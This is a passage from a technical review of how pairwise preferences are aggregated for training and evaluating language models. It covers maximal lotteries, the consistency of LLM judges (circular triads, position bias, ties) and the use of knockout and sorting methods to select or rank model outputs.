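When several people have judged each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their labels with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Blue then beats both other colours and comes first. Like the method Ge and colleagues tested, this can still violate Pareto optimality when the features limit the possible rankings. It also requires more labels and treats a 51 percent majority like a unanimous one. If the majority choices contain no cycle, widening the gaps between scores always improves the fit, so the size of the gaps depends on the penalty for large scores or on when developers stop training.

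### Training without a single score

Another approach is to use the pairwise preferences directly, without turning them into scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random. Its probabilities are chosen so that, in a head-to-head comparison with an option picked in any other way, the lottery's pick wins on average at least as many votes as it loses.

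If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the three-group cycle, it gives each option a probability of one-third. The probabilities differ when the majorities differ in size. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer a to b, 60 percent prefer b to c, and 65 percent prefer c to a. The maximal lottery then picks a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. Against a, b loses by 10 percentage points and c wins by 30, so the lottery's expected margin is 1/2 × (−10) + 1/6 × 30 = 0. Its expected margin against b and against c is also zero.

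With maximal lotteries, adding a copy of an option doesn't affect the total probability of the others. Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) for choices that involve chance. In the colour example, blue wins whether or not green is available, and how often each pair is compared doesn't matter as long as there are enough comparisons to measure each majority accurately.

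In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, a way to train language models on this principle. A preference model takes two answers together and estimates the share of people who would prefer each. Developers then train the language model to write answers that do well against another model's best replies. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal result is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

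*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) divides preferences into four cases that help compare the two approaches. The table assumes equal numbers of comparisons, ideal training and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| People's preferences | Training on scores favours | Nash-based training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the Bradley–Terry model | The Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner |
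| Have no cycles but don't follow the model | The Borda winner, which may be different | The Condorcet winner |
| Contain a cycle but have a Condorcet winner | The Borda winner, which may be different | The Condorcet winner |
| Have no Condorcet winner | The Borda winner | A mixture of answers |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested one of these methods, self-play preference optimisation, on the same colour preferences. The resulting model almost always answered blue, with or without green as an option. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with this method gave each colour about a third of the time. The model trained with standard RLHF answered green every time, and only chance in training determined which colour it gave.

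In each step of this method, the language model writes several answers, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. This resembles a Borda count, but the opponents come from the model being trained. As the model stops writing green, red loses its easy wins against green, and blue gains the advantage.

The experiment was much easier than real training. There were only three possible answers, each a single word, and the program looked up the share of people who preferred each colour in the data instead of estimating it with a preference model. A tenth of each training batch consisted of random colours, so that the language model kept trying all three. In real training, a language model can write an enormous number of answers, and it can't learn that one is better if it never tries it.

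Nash-based training also needs more computation. Scoring eight answers takes eight evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 28. When preferences form a cycle, the latest model may keep moving from one answer to the next, so the method returns a mixture of the models from all stages of training. Developers must either keep several models or train another one to imitate the mixture.

Keeping the pairwise preferences removes the effect of unequal comparison frequencies, but not the effect of missing comparisons. If developers never compare a with c in the three-group example, the preference model has to predict the result without data on that pair. If it predicts a 50–50 split, every maximal lottery picks a at least half the time and never picks b. If it predicts that a would win because a beats b and b beats c, the lottery always picks a.

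Some developers may also want a different compromise between majorities and minorities. If 60 percent of people prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another, a maximal lottery always gives the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model should give the two answers 60 and 40 percent of the time, so that it doesn't ignore the minority. A Bradley–Terry reward can produce this result because its scores reflect the size of the majority.

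Others want to maximise people's average satisfaction. By this standard, blue isn't always the right choice, even though it is the Condorcet winner. If the three people who prefer blue to red hardly care and the other two care a great deal, red is better. In 2025 Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF can fall far short of maximising average satisfaction when people's preferences differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reaches a more favourable conclusion for a version of RLHF that limits how high or low the scores can go.

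## Measurements of how consistent LLM judges are

An LLM judge that compares answers directly can produce a cycle, unlike a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. When there is a cycle, the order of comparisons can determine which answer wins. Published estimates of how often cycles occur range from zero to two-thirds. Most of that range comes from differences in what researchers count, though the judges also differ.

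### Counting circular triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the standard measure in 1940, as a test of how reliable a judge is. They called three options that form a cycle a circular triad. We can count these triads from each option's number of wins. In any three options without a cycle, exactly one beats the other two, and an option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. The number of circular triads among n options is therefore

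T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − (sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options)

The coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), compares T with the largest number possible:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

Here T_max is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A perfect ranking has ζ = 1.

In the earlier four-option example, x beats y, y beats z and w, z beats w and x, and w beats x. Options y and z have two wins each, while x and w have one. Because y and z each beat both other options in one triple, those two triples have no cycle. The other two of the four triples are circular, which is the maximum for four options, so ζ = 0.

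If we add an option v that beats all the others, v beats both other options in six of the ten triples, y and z still do so in one each, and the same two circular triads remain. Five options can have at most five circular triads, so ζ rises to only 0.6, yet the order of votes no longer matters because v is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, if 30 options form a perfect ranking except for a cycle among the top three, ζ is 0.999, but the order still decides which of the three wins. So ζ measures how well a single ranking fits all the comparisons, but it is a poor guide to whether an agenda can change the winner.

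ζ is also hard to compare across sets of different sizes. A judge that flips a coin makes a quarter of all triples circular on average, which gives an average ζ of 0.5 with four options but only 0.09 with 30. In large sets, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are circular.

### Consistency within a run and between runs

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on which homeless households should get help first and which emergency patients a hospital should treat first. The household records covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. The 500 patients came from a Boston hospital. For each pair of households, the judge read both sets of questionnaire answers and picked the household that seemed more likely to need homeless services again within two years. For patients, it read details such as vital signs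 and the main complaint.

Comparing every pair of families would take 243,253 comparisons, so the researchers drew 40 percent of the pairs at random. They turned the verdicts into a ranking, repeated the process with a new sample of pairs, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's τ (tau), is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.93 means the rankings agree on 96.5 percent of pairs.

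The judges were versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters, which makes them small and weak by the standards of late 2026.

| Cases | Measure | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | ζ within a run | 0.815 | 0.867 | 0.793 |
| Families | τ between runs | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| Young people | ζ within a run | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.839 |
| Young people | τ between runs | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
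| Patients | ζ within a run | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.819 |
| Patients | τ between runs | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.897 |

These values of ζ mean that between 2 and 5 percent of triples were circular. In every group, Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen had the highest τ. Qwen's lead is negligible for patients and young people, though, and each figure comes from only two runs. The results for families are the clearest evidence that the judge that is most consistent within a run may not give the most stable ranking across runs.

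A judge can score high on one measure and low on the other. A judge that made up a new ranking for each run would have ζ = 1 but a τ near zero. If a judge always gave the same cyclic verdicts, two complete runs would produce identical rankings even though ζ would be low.

The value of τ also depends on the number of comparisons. Each family took part in about 279 comparisons per run. When the researchers drew 40 percent of the pairs from a set of only 30 cases, each case took part in about 12, and the rankings usually agreed much less. The share of circular triads does not depend on the number of comparisons, so Pokharel and colleagues advise estimating it first with a small trial. They attribute a low ζ to the judge's verdicts and don't expect more data to help. They do expect more comparisons to help when ζ is high but τ is low.

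They also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same in random subsets of different sizes. They took this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because in that model cycles become rare as you extend the scale by adding evenly spaced options. But a random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the full set, whatever causes the cycles, so this comparison can't test the model.

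### Why published cycle rates differ so much

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found a cycle in 1,249 of 3,600 judge profiles, or 34.7 percent. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found cycles in at most 1.7 percent of the triples they tested. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of judge profiles and the second is a share of triples.

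Each profile covers one judge, five questions and seven AI systems of similar ability. Seven systems form 35 triples, and a profile is among the 1,249 if at least one of its triples is circular. The result is therefore compatible with only about 1 percent of all triples being circular.

Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce cyclic profiles like these, because different systems are good at different things. The judges scored each answer separately, and on any one question those scores rank the seven systems, possibly with ties. Cycles can appear only because Liu and colleagues pooled five questions, whose rankings can conflict in the same way as those of the three voters.

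Zarei and colleagues, by contrast, studied single judgments. Four language models each summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four LLM judges compared the summaries in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and in two layouts, with the article before or after the summaries. The four summaries of each article form four triples, which gives 800 triples across the 200 articles. The researchers counted a triple only if the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. This left between 117 and 365 triples for each combination of judge and layout. At most six of these were circular in any combination, and none were in four of the eight combinations.

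This filter removes more than half of the triples, probably including many of those whose summaries were hardest to tell apart. The low rate shows that a judge's stable preferences nearly always form a ranking, but an agenda that compares each pair only once will also use unstable preferences.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, report both kinds of rate for the same judgments. Their judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. The table shows their results for coherence and the share of documents that would contain a cycle if every triple were equally and independently likely to be circular.

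| Judge | Circular triads | Documents with a cycle | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

A rate of 1 or 2 percent per triple is thus enough to produce a cycle in about half of the documents. Mistral's cycles were also concentrated in certain documents. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were circular, which gives ζ = 0.15. When Llama judged fluency instead of coherence, two-thirds of the documents contained a cycle, probably because nearly all the summaries were fluent and differed little.

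Gupta and Kumar asked each judge about every pair three times. Three comparisons can't be split equally between the two possible orders, so position bias may have contributed to these cycles.

### Position bias and ties

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer is shown first both times, or whichever is shown second both times, it has reversed its verdict. When the judges in the *Guardian* experiment had to pick a winner, they reversed between 24 and 53 percent of their verdicts.

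A judge that guessed at random would reverse half its verdicts without favouring either position, so a high reversal rate alone does not prove position bias. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders for 52 percent of pairs, and whichever came second for only 1 percent. With the article after the summaries, it picked the second in both orders for 26 percent of pairs and the first for 7 percent. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Developers therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and assume it will be the same with another prompt.

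Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. Their evidence is indirect. The pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more similar in wording or content than the others, but two quite different summaries can be equally good.

Position bias can create cycles or hide them. Suppose three answers are equally good and the judge always picks the one it sees first:

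| Order of answers in each prompt | Winners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a–b, b–c, a–c | a, b, a | The ranking a, b, c |
| a–b, b–c, c–a | a, b, c | A cycle |

A judge that chooses only by position will produce a perfect ranking, with ζ = 1, if the software always lists answers in alphabetical order. If the order is random for each pair, a quarter of all triples will be circular on average. Position bias can also hide a real cycle by reversing one of its three verdicts.

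Position bias may explain why Qwen had a low ζ but a high τ. Pokharel and colleagues randomized the order of the two cases in each comparison, so a position bias would have created cycles within a run. Over hundreds of comparisons per family, however, the bias would mostly have cancelled out and left the ranking stable. A swap test would show whether this happened.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cycle rate of 0.44 for judgments of how engaging chatbot replies are. Each dialogue had six candidate replies, and if every pair has a single winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples, or 0.40, can be circular. Position bias may explain the excess. If the judge favoured whichever reply came first, some pairs may have been counted as wins for both replies, and a triple can then contain a cycle in each direction.

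Ties are a further problem because the formula for ζ needs a winner in every pair. Forcing the judge to choose makes position bias more likely when the answers are close. Researchers can instead record a tie whenever the judge reverses its verdict, or let it answer "equal". A recorded tie doesn't always mean the answers are close. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), for example, also counts a verdict as a tie when the software can't read it.

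In the *Guardian* experiment, adding an "equal" option made the judges less consistent in six of the eight settings. Judges often answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but offering it still raised the model's reversal rate from 53 to 70 percent when the article came first.

Combining the option to call a tie with a preliminary step, in which the judge analysed each summary separately, worked better. For judgments on one criterion at a time, the two changes together reduced disagreement between the orders by 44 to 65 percent. Much of this improvement came from judges declining to choose. They called half to two-thirds of the pairs equal in both orders, and picked the same winner in both for only 9 to 29 percent.

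Ties can also be intransitive, as when a ties with b and b ties with c, but a beats c. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) counts this pattern as an inconsistency, but it may only mean that the differences between a and b and between b and c are too small to notice. Even so, breaking such ties one at a time can leave c as the winner, as in the earlier committee example.

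### What the remedies remove and what they hide

A common correction for position bias averages the probabilities that the judge gives each answer in the two orders, instead of using only its verdicts. If a judge gives answer A a 70 percent chance of being better than B when A comes first, and 40 percent when B comes first, the average is 55 percent. Averaging removes a bias that raises A's probability when A comes first by as much as it lowers it when B comes first, but it hides how large the bias was. Probabilities of 100 and 10 percent also average 55 percent, although that judge reversed its verdict with great confidence. Averaging doesn't remove genuine cycles either. A judge's averaged probabilities can give A a 55 percent chance against B, B the same chance against C, and C the same chance against A.

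The probabilities may also be unreliable. Qian and colleagues used eight small open models to rank summaries, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores either to the averaged probabilities or to the winners alone. For single judges, scores based on the winners alone often correlated better with human ratings. With Qwen2.5-7B's judgments of coherence, for example, the correlation was 0.51 using winners and 0.45 using probabilities. When all eight judges were combined, the probabilities did better (0.49 compared with 0.47).

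Combining judges in this way, as a jury, cancels some of their errors. Qian and colleagues also designed a method that learns how much weight to give each judge from the comparisons alone. It divides the gap between two answers' scores by a number that is larger for judges whose probabilities fit the common ranking poorly. The learned weights correlated strongly with how rarely each judge produced cycles. The method raised the overall correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505 for summaries and from 0.585 to 0.599 for dialogues. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 for summaries and 0.637 for dialogues, so the jury about matched its best member on summaries and did worse on dialogues. A jury is still useful to a developer who has no human ratings and doesn't know which judge is best.

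A jury can't remove a bias that its members share. Weighting judges by consistency may even strengthen the bias, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer, for example, never reverses a verdict or produces a cycle. In the *Guardian* experiment, the longer summary won 74 percent of decided comparisons before the researchers fixed the length and 57 percent afterward. A jury can also produce cycles even if every judge is perfectly consistent, and fitting a single score to each answer then hides those cycles.

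Another approach is to filter cycles out of the preference data that developers use to train a judge. Yan Yu and colleagues published a method for this, ELSPR, in 2026. Filtering removes errors if the cycles come from careless labels. But cycles can also come from people who disagree, in which case every label may be sincere and deleting some of them hides the disagreement. A judge trained on the remaining data may be more consistent without being more accurate.

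Huang and colleagues applied filtering to evaluation questions instead. GPT-5 judged 20 language models on 80 questions in eight categories, along with four paraphrases of each question. Each version of a question produced its own win graph, and the researchers kept the half of these graphs in each category with the fewest short cycles. They compared the resulting ranking with that of Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, using a scale on which 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056, and a second judge showed a similar improvement. For humanities questions, however, GPT-5's distance rose from 0.044 to 0.061. The filter removes questions whose verdicts don't fit any ranking well, but some of those verdicts may reflect real differences in the models' strengths. On their own, the filtered results also make the judge look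 more consistent than it is.

Developers can instead keep all the verdicts and look for the ranking that contradicts as few of them as possible. Gupta and Kumar compared the rankings this produced with human rankings of the eight systems' coherence. Ranking by win rate did as well as this method for two judges, worse by one pair of systems out of 28 for a third, and better by one pair for a fourth. For Mistral, agreement with the human rankings was close to zero under every method, so resolving its cycles could not make its verdicts accurate.

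CloseSort, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, takes the strength of each preference into account. It gives option i two numbers, x_i and y_i, and sets the logarithm of the odds that i beats j to

x_i y_j − y_i x_j

If every y is 1, this is the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With other values, the options can form a cycle. For example, if we draw each option as an arrow from (0, 0) to (x, y), three options whose arrows are equally long and 120 degrees apart each beat the next. CloseSort adds one more arrow that makes the total zero, sorts all the arrows by angle, and starts the ranking just after the added one. When the odds have exactly this form, the result is the most probable ranking. In the 1,249 profiles with cycles, where the form was only an approximation, CloseSort's average shortfall from the best possible ranking was 44 percent smaller than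 a Borda ranking's. In the profiles without cycles, the Copeland rule did better than CloseSort. These comparisons measure how well a ranking fits the judge's verdicts, not whether people would agree with it.

CloseSort uses all the comparisons at once, so their order doesn't matter. But it still produces a ranking when the comparisons form a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by equal margins, the sum of the arrows has zero length, and the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b fit equally well. The software's tie-breaking rule then determines the winner, as the order of votes did for the three voters.

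## Experiments that select or rank model outputs by pairwise judgments

Developers can often get a better answer from a language model by having it write several and keeping one. Choosing which to keep is harder than generating them, especially when no program can check which are right, and many systems have an LLM judge compare them two at a time. The agenda then determines how many comparisons the judge makes, since n answers take only n − 1 in a knockout bracket but n(n − 1)/2 in a round robin.

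| Answers | Knockout | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 64 | 63 | 2,016 |
| 5,000 | 4,999 | 12,497,500 |

Some systems use knockout tournaments to avoid comparing every pair of options. *From What to Why* (2025) describes a system that looks for good conditions for chemical reactions. It pairs 5,000 candidates at random, has a panel of AI agents vote on each pair, and reshuffles the winners before each new round until 50 are left. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) uses a knockout to let a model choose among its own answers.

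Sequential elimination also takes n − 1 comparisons, but a bracket is faster because all the matches in a round can run at once. A bracket may also be slightly more likely to select the best option. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves for a special case that playing one match per round is the worst format for the strongest player, and conjectures that this holds generally. With Bradley–Terry strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the strongest option wins a randomly seeded bracket 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent if one randomly chosen pair meets in each round.

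### Reseeding the same bracket

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) reports the fullest test of seeding with LLM judges. A model writes eight answers to a problem, and the answers enter a knockout bracket. Five LLM judges decide each match, each comparing the two answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. Every judge compares the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, the software assigns its vote at random. Judges may abstain. The answer with more votes advances.

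Guan and Du drew five random seedings for each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.2 got right, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge. In the last column, the same judges approved or rejected each answer separately, without a bracket, and the answer with the most approvals won.

| Problems | Lowest seeding | Average | Highest seeding | Separate approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
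| AIME (150 competition maths problems) | 80.67 | 82.68 | 84.00 | 78.00 |
| HMMT (93 harder maths problems) | 36.56 | 38.06 | 40.86 | 36.56 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (300 expert questions) | 14.33 | 15.33 | 16.00 | 12.67 |
| Chess validity (300 games) | 68.67 | 70.60 | 71.33 | 62.00 |

In the chess task, the model reads a list of moves and must supply a legal destination for the last one. Guan and Du conclude that seeding matters little compared with the choice of method. That is clearly true for chess, where even the worst seeding beat separate approval by more than six points. It is less true for HMMT, where the best seeding beat the worst by four problems and the worst did no better than separate approval.

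The average score can also stay stable while the winning answers change. If the bracket made the result on 47 of the 300 chess problems a coin flip, the highest and lowest scores across five seedings would typically differ by about eight problems, which is the difference between 68.67 and 71.33 percent. Guan and Du report the scores but not how often the winning answer changed.

Having several correct answers in the same bracket hides the effect further, because the score is the same whichever of them wins. When a correct chess answer met an incorrect one, the judges chose the correct one 87.9 percent of the time. If that rate applied independently to every such match, a single correct answer among eight would win the bracket 68 percent of the time, but with two correct answers, one of them would win 87 percent of the time. A change of winner could matter a great deal for essays or business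 plans, where no two answers are interchangeable.

The individual judges were fairly consistent, with transitive verdicts on 89 to 98 percent of triples. But as with the sets of eight summaries in the last section, a failure rate of 2 percent still means about one inconsistent triple per problem. The bracket follows the majority of five judges, which can form cycles even when each judge is consistent, so we can't work out from the single-judge rates how often the seeding could change the winner.

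### Comparing the formats

Guan and Du also ran all 28 comparisons among GPT-5.2's eight answers to each chess problem. The Copeland winner was correct 75.67 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the knockout in their main experiment. All eight answers were wrong in 20 percent of the problems, so no selection method could have scored above 80 percent. Where at least one answer was correct, the knockout chose a wrong one in 30 problems and the Copeland rule in 13.

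Guan and Du take this as evidence that a knockout captures most of the information in a round robin. Picking an answer at random would have scored 57.33 percent, and the knockout achieved about 69 percent of the Copeland rule's improvement over that. But even the highest-scoring of the five seedings fell more than four points short of the Copeland score. Similar scores across random seedings don't rule out a substantial loss from using a bracket, because each seeding can eliminate about the same number of good answers.

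They also tested two intermediate formats. In double elimination, an answer drops out after its second loss. In a Swiss tournament, every answer stays in for a fixed number of rounds and is compared with answers that have similar records. The next table sets their chess results beside the results from *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the formats to train a model rather than to select a final answer.

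| Format | Comparisons among eight | Correct chess answers (Guan and Du) | Win rate of travel plans after training (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.00% | – |
| Single elimination with a seeding round | 14 | – | 32.5% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.33% | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.33% | 30.2% |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.67% | 32.9% |

The differences between single elimination, Swiss and double elimination in the chess column are no larger than those between seedings, so they may be due to seeding. When Guan and Du scored GPT-5.2's moves in grandmaster positions, double elimination did worst of the three.

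Zhang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write eight travel plans for each request, ranked the plans, and rewarded the model according to the ranking. The table shows how often the trained model's plans won against reference plans from stronger models. Before this training, the model won 16.4 percent of the time.

Training needs a ranking of all eight plans, so a bad draw does more harm. With random seeding and a perfect judge, the two best plans meet in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best plan is then eliminated in the same round as the worst. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first compare seven of the plans with the eighth, which the model writes by choosing its most probable next word at every step. They seed the plans by the results, and the top seed meets the bottom seed in the first round.

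The seeded bracket used half as many comparisons as a round robin and did almost as well. Zhang and colleagues credit the seeding, but they give no training result for single elimination with a random draw. The seeded bracket's lead over double elimination could therefore come from the format as well as the seeding.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each answer, as soon as the model finishes it, with three that finished earlier, without eliminating any. Raw win rates would favor answers that happened to face weak opponents, so the system fits Bradley–Terry scores, which account for opponents' strength. As with reward models, this fully corrects for the choice of pairs only if the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

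### When a knockout is sure to work

Several teams had used knockouts for selection before Guan and Du. As they recount, Yantao Liu and colleagues trained a judge called Pair Judge RM in 2025 and used it to pick solutions to maths problems through a knockout. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced judges that write out their reasoning before they choose. With eight answers to each maths problem, a randomly paired knockout was nearly as accurate as Elo ratings, a chess rating system, which the researchers designed for a round robin:

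| Judge | Knockout | Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, one judgment per pair | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| 7B, majority of eight judgments | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| 32B, one judgment per pair | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 32B, majority of eight judgments | 90.4% | 90.5% |

These gaps are much smaller than the one in the chess task, but the score again counts any correct answer as a success, so it doesn't show whether the two formats picked the same answer.

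Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout's chance of failure can be made as small as we like under two assumptions. The model must have some chance, p_gen, of writing a correct answer. And for every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, the judge must choose the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which must be above one half. If the model writes N answers and the majority of K independent judgments decides each match, then

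P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log2 N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that all N answers are wrong. The second is an upper bound on the chance that the correct answer we are following loses to an incorrect one in the bracket. If it loses to another correct answer, we follow the winner instead.

Adding more answers is enough to make a correct winner more likely, even if the judge compares each pair only once. Suppose a share p of the answers in a round are correct, and the judge picks a correct answer over an incorrect one with probability q. A match produces a correct winner if both answers are correct, or if only one is and the judge picks it. The share of correct answers in the next round is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q. If p starts at 0.2 and q is 0.7, the final winner is correct 43 percent of the time with eight answers and 72 percent with 64.

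The theory of agendas explains why the seeding doesn't affect this guarantee. If the judge favours the correct answer in every mixed pair, then with enough repetitions every correct answer beats every incorrect one. The top cycle then contains only correct answers, so the winner is correct in any order, though the order can affect which correct answer wins.

That protection disappears if the judge reliably prefers even one wrong answer to a correct one. Suppose the only correct answer, c, loses to a persuasive wrong answer, w, but beats all the others, and the others beat w. Then c wins the bracket only if one of the others knocks out w before c meets it. Repeating the comparisons makes this worse because w then beats c more reliably.

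Chen and colleagues therefore propose comparing each answer with several others picked at random and choosing the one with the highest average win rate. This method can tolerate a wrong judgment between c and w. It requires only that the model sometimes writes a correct answer with a higher average win rate than every incorrect one.

But this condition can fail when the knockout's condition holds. Suppose a tenth of the model's answers are the correct answer c, a tenth are a wrong answer w, and the rest are other wrong answers. If c beats every wrong answer 60 percent of the time and w beats the other wrong answers every time, then w has an average win rate of 89 percent and c has 59 percent. Ranking by average win rate therefore favours w, although c would win a knockout with enough repetitions. The Borda count can fail to choose a Condorcet winner in the same way.

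On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B together. A knockout with 64 answers raised accuracy from 45 to 55 percent. When they reran the method on only the problems that seemed to meet its assumptions, accuracy rose from 55 to 80 percent and then levelled off. Given the same answers, the average-win-rate method did about as well as the knockout. With 16 answers, comparing each one with four or five others was enough to match the accuracy of a full round robin.

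### Sorting documents with a language model

Search systems often need a full ranking, or at least the top ten. Typically, a simple program finds about 100 documents that share words with the query, and a language model then reorders them. Comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons per query, so developers use sorting methods that select the next pair based on the results so far.

*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) compares two such methods with a full round robin. A sliding pass starts at the bottom of the list and compares each document with the one above it, swapping them if the model prefers the lower one. The winner is then compared with the next document up, so a pass is a sequential elimination in which the document initially at the top enters last. One pass determines first place, and further passes determine the places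 below it.

Heapsort arranges the documents in a tree in which each one beats the two directly below it. It removes the document at the top, moves another into the gap, and repairs the tree with a few more comparisons. For 100 documents, it needs at most about 300 comparisons to find the first ten.

Both methods skip most pairs and infer the missing results by assuming transitivity. When the judgments form a cycle, the output therefore depends on the starting list. Suppose again that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The last column shows a third method, quicksort, which compares every other document with one chosen document, the pivot, and puts the winners above it and the losers below.

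| Starting list | After sliding passes | After heapsort | After quicksort, with the first document as pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| b, c, a | b, c, a | b, c, a | a, b, c |
| c, a, b | c, a, b | c, a, b | b, c, a |

Sliding passes and heapsort leave all three lists unchanged. Quicksort always puts the pivot in the middle. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) recommends quicksort for language models because the software can send many comparisons with the same pivot at once, but it does not solve the problem of inconsistent judgments.

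*LLM-RankFusion* (2024) shows how large the effect can be in practice. The researchers ranked documents by comparing every pair, then used the reverse of that ranking as the starting order. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the first ten places are filled with relevant documents. Bubblesort consists of sliding passes.

| Model and method | Ordinary search results | Reversed list |
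|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL, bubblesort | 67.87 | 27.54 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, heapsort | 70.65 | 67.42 |
| Flan-UL2, bubblesort | 72.63 | 42.33 |
| Flan-UL2, heapsort | 72.45 | 69.95 |

With a perfectly consistent judge and enough passes, the starting order would make no difference. But a document at the bottom of a list of 100 has to win 99 comparisons in a row to reach the top in one pass. If it has a 99 percent chance of winning each comparison, it succeeds only 37 percent of the time. In heapsort it has to climb six levels, with at most two comparisons at each, so it succeeds at least 89 percent of the time.

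The reversed list is a deliberate worst case. *ListT5* (2024) reports a milder test, in which the researchers shuffled the search results before a model ranked them in small groups. The average score fell by 0.4 points with a tournament-based sorting method and by 1.2 points with sliding groups. An older system using GPT-3.5 lost 8.8 points. Part of such a loss may be unavoidable, because the original order contains evidence about which documents are relevant. A method that favours documents near the top will therefore do better when the first search is good and worse when it is poor.

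The other documents presented with a passage can also change whether a model judges it relevant. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp looks relevant beside one explaining that otters eat urchins, but a model may reject it without the passage about otters.

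In one experiment, a model judged the same relevant document 30 times, in groups of ten. Compared with repeating an identical prompt, shuffling the order and changing the other documents together accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in its verdicts, and most of that was due to order. With groups of two, the share was about 25 percent. The proposed remedy is to judge each document in many different groups and average the results, which makes the ranking less dependent on any one grouping.

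### Reporting ties instead of breaking them

Documents in a cycle have no consistent order, so a ranking method can report them as tied. The method in *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) does this by sorting documents into tiers. Two documents share a tier if chains of wins lead from each to the other. The first tier is therefore the top cycle of the whole list, the second is the top cycle of what remains, and so on. If a, b and c form a cycle and each beats d, the method ranks a, b and c as tied, ahead of d.

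BlitzRank shows the model 10 or 20 documents at a time and records the result for every pair. If a beats b in one group and b beats c in another, it ranks a above c without comparing them. It stops once it has determined how each of the current top ten ranks against every other document.

Averaged over 14 sets of queries and two models, BlitzRank with groups of ten scored 56.9 using about 42,000 input tokens (pieces of text) per query, while pairwise sorting scored 57.0 using 324,000. Most of the reduction probably comes from the larger groups and the chains rather than from the ties themselves, but the tiers let the method use those chains without requiring the assumption that every cycle has a correct order.

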